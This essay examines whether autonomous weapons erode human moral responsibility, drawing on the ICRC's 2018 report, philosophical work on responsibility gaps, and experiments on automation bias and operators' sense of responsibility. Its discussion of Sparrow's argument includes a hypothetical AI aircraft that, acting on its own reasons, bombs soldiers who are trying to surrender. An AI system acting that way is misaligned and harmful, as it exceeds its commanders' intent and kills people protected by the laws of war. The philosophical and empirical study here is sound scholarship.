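# Erosion of moral responsibility through autonomy in weapon systems

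## The Red Cross argument of 2018

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces already use a few kinds: warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, protection systems on tanks, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. States have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many have preferred to focus on law. There is also a moral worry that people who leave the choice of target to a machine may carry less responsibility for the killing, or may stop exercising the responsibility they carry.

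The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the law of armed conflict, set out that worry in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The report drew on a two-day meeting with fourteen independent experts in August 2017, including the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Alex Leveringhaus. Neil Davison of the ICRC wrote it, and its conclusions are the ICRC's, not necessarily the experts'. The ICRC then submitted it to the United Nations expert group on these weapons, which met from 9 to 13 April 2018 (Arms Control Today, 2018). In March 2019 the ICRC was still warning states of a "diffusion of moral responsibility in decisions to use force".

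The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, however simple its machinery. It calls selecting and attacking the "critical functions". Selecting means searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking a target, and attacking means using force against it, or neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC keeps this definition in its current legal paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which counts a landmine as an "unsophisticated" autonomous weapon. A missile that only steers itself, or locks on to a target someone has already picked, does not count. The paper does not cover decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets while a human authorises the attack. It does not cover ethics either, and for the moral argument the ICRC still refers readers to its 2018 report.

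### Being responsible, being held responsible, feeling responsible

"Responsibility" means three different things in this debate. An officer who activates a weapon that later destroys a truck is morally responsible for the attack if she owes a justification for it and can deserve blame or praise for it. Whether anyone holds her responsible is a separate question of accountability, which depends on investigators, courts and superiors who make her explain herself and face consequences. She may also have or lack a sense of responsibility, which is the feeling that she must answer for the truck and the care that goes with that feeling.

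Any of these can occur without the others. A commander can escape trial for something he plainly did, and people torment themselves over accidents for which nobody could blame them. A law that made officers liable for everything their weapons hit would address accountability but might leave the officers feeling nothing. The ICRC does not distinguish between the three, so a reader has to check which one each step of its argument concerns.

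### From a target signature to an attack

The argument starts from the premise that only people have responsibilities, so responsibility for a decision to use force cannot pass to a machine or a computer program. Hardly anyone disputes this. States endorsed much the same principle in 2019, and the United States affirmed it in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), although it opposes the new rules the ICRC wants.

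If no responsibility can pass to the machine, all of it stays with people, but the ICRC is still concerned with what those people must do. Commanders and operators must "uphold" their moral responsibility, and on the view the ICRC reports, this requires a direct connection between their intent and the outcome of the attack. They need to understand how the weapon will function and what will follow from activating it in the circumstances.

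An autonomous weapon loosens this connection because its user approves attacks only in general terms. The ICRC gives the example of an armoured vehicle. A soldier with an ordinary or remote-controlled weapon decides to attack a particular vehicle, at a particular street corner, now. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies a target signature (the technical description that triggers an attack when the sensor data match it), an area and a period of minutes or hours. She approves attacks on armoured vehicles that fit the signature within those limits, without knowing which vehicle the weapon will strike. Even if the signature is narrowed to one model, several vehicles may fit it. The ICRC concludes that the user does not apply her intent to each specific attack.

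The last step in the argument is that a technology diminishes moral responsibility if it prevents people from giving reasons. For the ICRC, giving reasons is what establishes moral responsibility, and it also makes people feel that others have treated them justly. Suppose the weapon hits a vehicle behind a farmhouse two hours after launch, and someone asks why. The causal explanation is that the vehicle matched the signature. But the ICRC doubts that anyone could offer "a reason, an ethical justification" for attacking the vehicle in the situation it was in, because nobody had considered that situation.

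The ICRC hedges most of this argument. It uses "some argue" for the claim that intent must connect with the outcome, and "it can be argued" for the claim that the user's intent does not reach each attack. It concludes without a hedge that removing human intent from a specific attack "weakens moral responsibility by preventing considerations of humanity". That conclusion is firmer than the earlier steps strictly allow.

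The idea of a link between intent and outcome is also ambiguous. It could mean foresight, where the user can predict what the weapon will do, or choice, where a person picks the target. The ICRC uses both meanings. It describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intent with consequences, which is the foresight reading, but adds that a weapon might attack combatants very reliably and still raise the ethical concern, which makes sense only on the choice reading. The difference matters because better engineering and testing can improve foresight but cannot restore the choice of a particular target, since handing over that choice is what makes the weapon autonomous. Three years later, the ICRC (2021) adopted the choice reading in its formal position, distinguishing autonomous weapons from others by whether a person chooses the specific target.

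Almost all of this argument is about responsibility itself. The 2018 report discusses what people feel only briefly, in two places. First, it mentions the "moral buffer", the engineer Mary Cummings's term for the way operators may shift responsibility on to a machine that they see as a legitimate authority. Second, it lists among the ethical objections that autonomy would move people further from the battlefield, physically and psychologically, and make violence easier or less controlled. Its source for this objection is Leveringhaus's post for the ICRC's blog, *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017), which traces the wish to strike from further away back to the bow and arrow. Neither point supports the claim about intent, because a commander can feel guilty about an attack without having chosen the specific target.

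### Landmines, and the choice not to fire

The ICRC finds a precedent for the problem in landmines. Soldiers who lay a landmine know where it is, but they do not know who or what will set it off, or when. The ICRC suggests that laying a mine might already count as a crude way of handing over the choice of whom to kill. It cites the US Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual*, which describes mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Leveringhaus suggests in *Much Ado About Killer Robots* that mines differ from the weapons now under discussion because a mine is merely a mechanical device, while the newer weapons take in information, analyse it and settle on a course of action. This difference does not affect the argument about intent, because in both cases the user no longer chooses the target.

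The parallel with anti-personnel mines shows that the argument needs no assumptions about artificial intelligence, but it also exposes a weakness. By the ICRC's own account, the case for banning these mines in 1997 rested on what they did to civilians, made worse by the fact that mines stay live indefinitely. Campaigners did not need to claim that the armies laying them had lost any responsibility. Most people would say that an army is fully responsible when a farmer steps on its mine, and would say so more firmly because the army left it where anyone could tread on it. A person can act on a general intention ("whoever comes this way") and still be to blame for every result. So if erosion means that the user becomes less blameworthy, it does not follow from the generality of the decision.

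The word "uphold" suggests a better reading. A responsible person looks at the case in front of her, weighs it, and could decide otherwise. The minelayer has given up the chance to do this, whatever blame he deserves. The ICRC illustrates the point with an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, one that attacks people directly. It thinks it highly doubtful that anyone could program a machine to recognise an enemy combatant, since the description would have to exclude people who are surrendering or wounded, and a person's status can change from one moment to the next. Even if someone managed it, the weapon would attack whenever a person matched the description, whereas a human in control of a weapon could decide not to fire at the same lawful target.

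The ICRC took this thought from a 2016 book by Leveringhaus, who restated and tested it in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022). He calls it the Argument from Human Agency. Soldiers have often held their fire, even under orders to shoot, but with a weapon that needs no operator after launch, nobody can revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus accepts that enemy combatants have no right to this leniency, because the laws and ethics of war permit killing them, but he argues that pity, empathy and mercy can still be good grounds for sparing them. Many combatants die only because of where they happened to be at the time.

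Leveringhaus acknowledges that his argument does not rest on a right of the victim, so other goods can outweigh it. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, that might justify the loss. The argument does mean that defenders of these weapons need a stronger justification. It is weaker for targets such as incoming missiles, to which nobody shows mercy. But an armoured vehicle, the ICRC's own example, normally has a crew inside, so attacking one is less purely an attack on an object than it looks. The ICRC gave the idea more prominence in its 2021 position, where it warns that taking human agency out of life-and-death decisions "removes the possibility for restraint".

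### Why legal responsibility is not enough

The obvious reply is to hold the commander who authorises activation responsible for the results, or the programmer and manufacturer if the weapon malfunctions. The ICRC observes that armed forces typically do this with existing weapons, and it grants that doing so addresses legal responsibility "to some extent". But it has doubts even about legal responsibility, because the accused may have lacked the knowledge or intent that a crime requires, or there may be too little evidence to prove the case.

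The ICRC's main objection would stand even if courts worked perfectly. A legal process can determine who is accountable for a strike, but it cannot supply that person's reasons for it. A commander who is legally liable for every strike may still be unable to say why a particular vehicle behind a farmhouse was hit, except that it matched the weapon's target profile. In a post that accompanied the report, the ICRC wrote that it is not enough to say that "humans have developed, deployed and activated the weapon system".

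The ICRC's later legal work makes this contrast less sharp. In the 2026 paper, the ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins at activation. It requires the user to assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period. It also insists that humans always make the decision to attack, even when people describe the machine as "deciding". Asked about the farmhouse, a user who had done all of this could explain why she expected anything matching the signature in that valley, on that afternoon, to be a lawful target, and why she thought the remaining risk acceptable. Her explanation would be a justification for a policy rather than for a single strike. Much of the disagreement between the ICRC and its critics is about whether that kind of justification is good enough for killing people.

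### General orders and area fire

Ordinary warfare is the hardest case for the claim about intent, because commanders have never chosen every target. An officer might tell a platoon to hold a bridge until dawn and stop any armour that tries to cross, without knowing which tanks will come or when. Her order has the same form as the instructions to an autonomous weapon, with a type of target, a place and a period.

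The United States has built its position on this kind of general intention. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which it submitted to the UN expert group four months after the ICRC's report, identifies the key issue as whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. In its 2020 commentaries, the United States adds that the law permits a weapon to select and engage targets that its operator "has not expressly intended to strike". Operators can intend to attack a class of things, such as any projectile flying at their vehicle, provided the weapon is reliable enough at hitting only that class. Active protection systems on tanks support the American position, because no one picks out the incoming rocket, yet it would be odd to say that the crew's responsibility for shooting it down had eroded.

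The usual reply about general orders is that a platoon consists of people. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) rejects counting soldiers as autonomous weapons because doing so "greatly misrepresents their agency, ethical and legal responsibility, and capacity for novel action". The claim about novel action is the weakest part of this reply. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes how an uncrewed ground vehicle could receive a commander's intent as a set of objectives and constraints, then put together a sequence of actions that nobody had programmed for the situation it met. The vehicle would have a functional model of the mission, not a human understanding of it. So machines may well come to carry out general orders with some flexibility, but they still would not be answerable for what they did or refuse on grounds of conscience. The soldier at the bridge can see that the tank's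 crew is trying to surrender, or decide that this is not worth killing for, and he must answer for what he does.

This reply shows why general orders to soldiers leave no gap in moral responsibility: a soldier still judges each attack. But it does not save the claim about intent as the ICRC reports it. The officer never applied her intent to the particular tank, and nobody thinks this makes her less responsible. So responsible use of force cannot require the commander's intent in every attack, though it may require some person's judgement in each one. This weaker premise fits what the ICRC says about restraint better than the ICRC's own wording does.

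Area fire is a more awkward case because no second person makes the judgement. The United States argues that using an autonomous weapon confined to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, is analogous to firing artillery at the same ground. Leveringhaus uses the similar example of a mortar shell fired towards enemy positions. The shell may kill any of the soldiers nearby, or none, and we might never know why it killed one rather than another. He calls an autonomous weapon's selection of one target among those that fit its criteria a "micro-choice", and sees no clear reason why it should differ morally from the artillery operator's decision to fire the shell. If lacking a reason for each individual death eroded responsibility, it would already have eroded the responsibility of gunners.

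Richard Moyes gave the best answer to this in *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs apply force to a "where and when", in that a commander judges that the target is at a certain place and time and directs the force there. Mines, missile defences and other sensor-triggered weapons apply force to a "what", and what the sensors detect determines where and when the strike happens. The ICRC's 2018 report draws a similar contrast in a footnote about cruise missiles. A cruise missile may fly a long way and arrive long after launch, but somebody meant it to hit a specific target at a specific time.

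The answer is convincing for the cruise missile. Distance and delay do not make a weapon autonomous, and the person who launched the missile can explain why they chose that building. The answer works only partly for the mortar. The gunner decides to strike a particular place at a particular time, based on what he believes about that place at that moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon makes no such decision about any single strike. But the gunner does not choose whom to kill, and after firing he can no more show mercy than a machine can. His judgement is more recent and more specific to the place than that of an autonomous weapon's user, but these are differences of degree. The ICRC partly concedes this when it asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" and admits that how close remains an open question. It also contrasts a ten-minute flight with a two-day loiter. A weapon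 that searches a headquarters compound for ten minutes is morally much closer to the mortar than to the minefield. The ICRC's description clearly fits only when the search is so long and wide that the user's knowledge of the place is out of date before the weapon fires.

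## The responsibility gap and how erosion differs from it

Philosophers worried about machines and responsibility well before the ICRC did. They feared that a machine might cause harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed, and they called this a responsibility gap. The idea rests on different premises from "erosion", and an answer to one may not answer the other. The two are easy to confuse, and the ICRC does so in one place.

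### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the term. He was writing about machines in general, and missiles appear only in passing. With an ordinary device, he argues, the manufacturer specifies what the device will do and so hands control of it to the operator, and responsibility goes with the control. If a candle burns down the house in normal use, its owner is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manufacturer can write such a specification for a machine that picks up new behaviour while it works. The argument then runs:

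1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so they do not have enough control over it.
3. For some of the harm these machines cause, therefore, we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

Most of the article defends the second premise. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers can only infer it from tests. A system that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error while in use, so its weights keep changing after testing ends. Its errors are part of how it learns, and better engineering would not remove them.

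One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to avoid terrain that looks difficult. It then drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on information it gathered only after landing. Matthias raises the same question of responsibility about a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power and then runs into a child.

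The weak point is the step from prediction to control. Nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do, but its makers may know quite well how often it goes wrong. Matthias says in a footnote that a statistic about lift performance is no guarantee against error, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. That inference seems hasty. A driver who knows that her brakes fail one time in a hundred and drives anyway is to blame for the resulting crash, even though she could not have predicted when it would happen.

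### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. He rules out any malfunction or targeting error. The machine acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the killing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

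Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the designers only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. More importantly, they built it to learn and to make choices they did not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow agrees that this works if "autonomous" means only that the weapon is somewhat unpredictable. An artillery officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and answers for it if they do. But Sparrow has in mind a weapon that really chooses its own targets, so that the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more a weapon acts on its own choices, the less fair it is to punish the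 officer for them.

We could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse, so damaging a robot or docking its wages would not count. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a person in the moral sense, and sending it to war would defeat the armies' purpose in using machines, which was to avoid sending people to die.

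Sparrow compares his aircraft to a child soldier. Child soldiers are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. He expects machines to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

This rules out the weapon only if we add the premise that a just war requires someone we can hold responsible for the deaths. Sparrow thinks this is the least we owe an enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for the occasional blameless accident, but rejects a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer for the people it kills. Matthias had thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that sending them to war would be unethical.

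### Where the two ideas part

The ICRC cites Sparrow's article in its 2018 list of the main ethical objections, where it uses the phrase "responsibility gap" for a situation in which "humans cannot uphold their moral responsibility". This differs from the case Matthias and Sparrow described, in which nobody is to blame, because the people the ICRC describes still have a responsibility but cannot live up to it.

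A responsibility gap arises after a harm, when people look for someone to answer for it and find nobody. Sparrow's argument therefore requires an atrocity. Erosion happens while people prepare and carry out an attack, even if the attack goes exactly to plan. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys the kind of armoured vehicle its user hoped it would hit, with no civilians nearby. Nobody would look for a culprit, but the ICRC would still object that no person had considered that particular vehicle.

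The two ideas also cover different weapons. Matthias's argument applies only to machines that learn, and Sparrow's only to machines with something like ends of their own. Sparrow himself considered the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The ICRC's objection, as its parallel with landmines showed, also covers simple machinery. It therefore applies to a loitering munition with fixed, well-understood software, which Sparrow's argument does not cover.

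Better prediction affects the responsibility gap and erosion differently. If engineers froze a weapon's software before launch and tested it until commanders knew what it would do, the second premise of Matthias's argument would be false for that weapon. The ICRC would welcome the tests, but the machine would still select the target, so the concern about erosion would remain.

Sparrow comes closest to the ICRC in an aside about anti-personnel mines, where he suggests that nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who dies when an army uses them. His argument about designers, commanders and machines cannot explain this lack of responsibility, because a mine does not learn and has no goals. He must mean that no person ever decides about the particular victim. The ICRC made the same complaint eleven years later.

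Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to connect the two ideas. They argue that "the" responsibility gap is really at least four problems:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame | A crash involving a self-driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
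| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own conduct to one another | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software |
| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain their decisions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot inspect |
| Active responsibility | People are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations | Soldiers misuse a new weapon because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from superiors |

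Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with culpability. None of the four requires a machine that learns, since a large bureaucracy can produce all four by spreading a decision over many people.

The active responsibility gap is the closest concept in this literature to erosion. The soldiers in the example know they must use the weapon lawfully, but they lack the skill or strength of character to do it. A court might well find them or their superiors guilty. So people can fail in active responsibility even when there are people to blame.

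However, the idea of active responsibility only partly matches the ICRC's argument. An officer with full awareness, training and motivation would still have no chance to assess a vehicle that her weapon finds two hours after launch. Active responsibility fits a loss of care better than it fits the claim about intent.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also suggest a causal link between the responsibility gap and erosion. If the people who design and operate a system can expect to escape blame, they have less incentive to be careful. A gap after one attack could then contribute to erosion before the next.

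### Is there a gap at all?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the child-soldier comparison against Sparrow. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Even if the children were too immature to be responsible for the people they killed, Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible, because they armed the children and led them out knowing what would probably follow. They would have been responsible even if Kony's purposes had not been evil. Driving is a perfectly good thing to do, but it is negligent to give a learner the keys and let him drive alone. An officer who sends out a weapon that is not quite fit to make its own judgements is negligent in the same way.

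This seriously weakens the comparison, which Sparrow's case relied on heavily. But Simpson and Müller accept a narrower responsibility gap. Suppose a soundly built bridge collapses after rain so heavy that engineers expect it once in 300 years. People may die, but nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build a bridge that could withstand such rain. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level", and they think weapons can have one too. For example, it might be permissible to use a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and nobody would then be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths.

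Simpson and Müller require that the robots put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows. They are concerned with whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it, not with whether someone is to blame for every death. So they disagree with Sparrow partly about his premise on just war.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless deaths are acceptable, but reply that this argument comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care looks like when they build a bridge, but lawyers disagree about whether anyone can set a comparable standard for software whose behaviour emerges in use and depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users. This is a serious practical objection, though it would lose its force if states agreed on a standard and tested weapons against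 it.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that commanders lack control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if giving a certain order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen if she did not give the order. Suppose she sends an autonomous drone, out of radio contact, to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets. She does not control whether it bombs a particular target, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led it to another target, or to none. But she does control whether there is any risk of a bombing, and Himmelreich argues that this is enough to satisfy the requirement of control.

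Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who holds two victims and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. It would be absurd to excuse the killer because he does not control which victim dies. The case is a good answer to Matthias's footnote about statistics. The killer means harm and the commander may not, so Himmelreich adds the head of a mountain rescue team who orders a risky attempt to save a climber, in which the climber and a ranger die. She has to answer for taking the risk even if she does not deserve blame. He also thinks a drone commander meets the foresight requirement, since anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target.

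Himmelreich acknowledges that control is only one condition of responsibility. He has shown that a commander may have to answer for her decision, not that she is always blameworthy. On his account, she is responsible for the risk she took but, strictly speaking, not for this bombing. Here he partly agrees with the ICRC, which had said that her intent does not extend to each attack. They still disagree about whether responsibility for the risk is enough.

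Robillard (2017), in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, rejects the idea of a rebellious machine and writes that there are "no killer robots, just us". If he is right, Sparrow's aircraft is a fiction and we can judge only people's choices.

Recent writers have concentrated on what the people who make, deploy and operate these weapons know. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share that responsibility. Sharing does not dilute it, because each of them is responsible for the outcome jointly with the others. Miller says that there is "arguably" no moral gap. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation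 and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller 2025), published six months earlier, denied a moral gap without that qualification but allowed that there may be a legal one. Miller nevertheless wants a ban on autonomous weapons that no human can override once they are active.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter for a US government institute, Lukas Filler blames any responsibility gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than on the technology. The US Navy relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. By the same principle, officers are culpable for authorising a weapon they cannot reliably understand. Filler adds that software can keep detailed records of what went into its decisions, which may make it easier to hold a commander accountable.

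Sparrow would accept that armies can make such a rule, but he doubted that it was fair to the officer. The unfairness largely disappears if she knew the danger and used the weapon anyway, so Miller and Filler's reply is strong for any weapon with known defects. It is weaker if the weapon was so well tested that using it was reasonable, and it then did something nobody had reason to expect. In that case there may be nobody to blame, and the dispute returns to whether we can tolerate that, as Simpson and Müller think we can.

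### Whether closing the gap would stop erosion

Filler does not think it would be enough for armies to close the gap completely, so that an officer deserved the blame for every wrongful death. He mainly fears that artificial intelligence will let people make lethal decisions while "feeling both legally compliant and morally exonerated". Software divides the decision into small steps, such as classifying an object, scoring the confidence of the match and recommending a strike, so each person involved can think of himself as a technician. The officer at the end of this process tells herself that the system certified the risk. Filler thinks that she is as much to blame as any commander ever was, but that she does not feel it.

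Filler's account of erosion differs slightly from the ICRC's. His concern is the commander's conscience, and he accepts that she may set the categories of target and the limits in advance and leave the execution to a machine, provided she does so with care. The ICRC also wants a person to exercise judgement about each attack.

The prospect of blame can make people more careful. If Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right about incentives, an officer who expects to answer for every strike will ask for more tests, a smaller area and a shorter flight. But she may also protect herself by collecting proof that she followed procedure, which is the habit of mind Filler wants to discourage. Even a strict rule about blame does not give her the chance to see that a vehicle's crew is trying to surrender.

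A responsibility gap can also occur without erosion. Suppose an officer insists on thorough tests, picks an empty valley and worries about the attack all night. The weapon then fails in a way no test had revealed and kills a farmer. There may be nobody to blame for his death, even though the officer's sense of responsibility never weakened.

Filler supports his claim about conscience partly by analogy with Hannah Arendt's account of how administrative routine in twentieth-century bureaucracies diluted the responsibility of the people who ran them. The analogy is a good reason to look for the same effect in people who use autonomous weapons, but experiments are needed to find out whether they feel less responsible.

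## Whether people feel less responsible when a machine decides

Whether commanders and operators feel less responsible when a machine chooses the target is a psychological question that reasoning about intent cannot settle. Researchers have studied it in three ways. Some measure how responsible the users of a machine feel. Others observe what users do, such as whether they follow a machine's bad advice. A few describe an incident to onlookers and ask whom they blame. Only the first method directly tests whether people feel less responsible, because an operator may follow bad advice and still feel guilty, and onlookers may blame a general who feels no guilt.

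### Four ways the feeling might weaken

The ICRC took the idea of the moral buffer, in which operators shift responsibility on to a machine, from a 2006 article by Cummings about the design of decision-support systems. The ICRC offers little evidence for the idea. In the sentence it quotes, Cummings writes only that highly automated systems "can possibly" have this effect. The ICRC adds that such problems are already evident in civilian systems, citing a pilot who had to take over from a failed autopilot without understanding the situation, drivers who relied too heavily on their cars' autopilots, and "flash crashes" in automated trading. The people in these examples were confused or too trusting, but nothing suggests that they thought the machine was responsible for the result.

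Filler's warning that software will leave commanders feeling morally exonerated, which he likens to a "moral car wash", is also an argument without data.

The moral buffer, which makes people feel less responsible for a decision, is easy to confuse with automation bias, which makes them trust a machine too much. An officer with automation bias believes the software too readily when it labels a truck hostile, but she may still feel fully responsible for the strike. An officer behind a moral buffer may doubt the label and approve the strike anyway, because she feels that the blame will fall on the machine.

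The other two explanations are older than computers. One is distance from the target, which the ICRC listed among the ethical objections. The other is that many people share the work of an attack, which Filler thinks lets each of them feel like a technician.

### What users feel

The most recent direct test, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), used a simple online game unrelated to weapons. The player pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

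To measure players' sense of agency, the experience of having brought something about, the experimenters asked them how far they had caused the movement. They also tested for intentional binding, people's tendency to underestimate the time between their action and an event they feel they caused. The 47 players in the analysis showed binding between the key press and the computer's announcement, but not between the announcement and the movement, whichever key they had pressed. An earlier version with 35 people also found no binding for the final outcome. When asked directly, however, players mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when they had pressed the space bar.

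Pressing the space bar is a bit like approving attacks in general terms, and pressing an arrow key is a bit like picking a target, so the players' answers are roughly what the ICRC would predict. But the players who pressed the space bar had not chosen the direction, so their answers were accurate and not evasive. Didion and colleagues also note that an earlier experiment found no gut feeling of agency over the outcome when one person led and another followed. Some of the loss may therefore come from acting through any intermediary, whether a machine or a platoon.

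Choice also mattered in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 274 members of the public oversaw a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six possible actions available, or only four, two or one. The last flight always ended in a crash, and participants then rated their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale.

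Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash. Those with two options did not differ significantly from those with six. The feeling of responsibility therefore dropped when the only alternative was to do nothing, rather than fading steadily as the machine took over more of the work. The idea of a moral buffer instead predicts that people who still have a real choice will feel less responsible for it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". A supervisor might then feel responsible for an outcome she had no real power to prevent.

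The evidence closest to the ICRC's worry comes from *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), in which military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI support, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with a cautious AI. The cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Since this happened even with the cautious AI, they were not only disowning attacks that the AI had favoured.

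This result does support the moral buffer. The cadets made every decision themselves, and a machine cannot take a share of moral responsibility, so they had no good reason to report less of it. However, their stated responsibility fell even though an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials. There was also a mismatch in Didion's game, where people claimed an outcome as their own despite having shown no implicit sense of agency over it. Neither people's own reports nor indirect measures of agency can simply be treated as measures of the sense of responsibility.

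In interviews reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had treated an AI model as a guide to the "correct" answer on moral questions still felt that the answer was theirs. One recalled, "I was making this decision entirely on my own." This is some evidence against the moral buffer, but it is not very reassuring, because people can sincerely feel that a decision is theirs and still overlook how much the machine influenced it.

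### Following a machine's advice

Studies of behaviour can show whether people take care, but usually not whether a weakened conscience explains their carelessness. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people who had attended university. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

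On the easier trials, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The cadets had also done better in practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52%, but the gap in automation bias remained after adjusting statistically for this.

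Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study had linked automation bias to experience with AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain why the cadets did better, but their experiment did not test this. It also covered only errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and could not detect errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

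People did far worse in a task where they could not check the answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that simulated drone missions, with 135 and 423 participants. In each trial, eight images flashed past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision about killing in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second, and accuracy in the first experiment fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

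Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their minds to agree with it more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people did so at least partly because they thought the robot was good at the task, not just out of deference to authority. This finding fits automation bias better than the moral buffer. The experiments measured participants' confidence, but not their guilt or sense of responsibility.

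The contrast with West Point suggests that a lot depends on whether people can check the machine. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes simulated battlefield scenarios from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot. AI assistance did not significantly influence their choices when the situation was simple enough for them to trust what they saw. An officer is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants when she approves a target that software found in data she cannot inspect.

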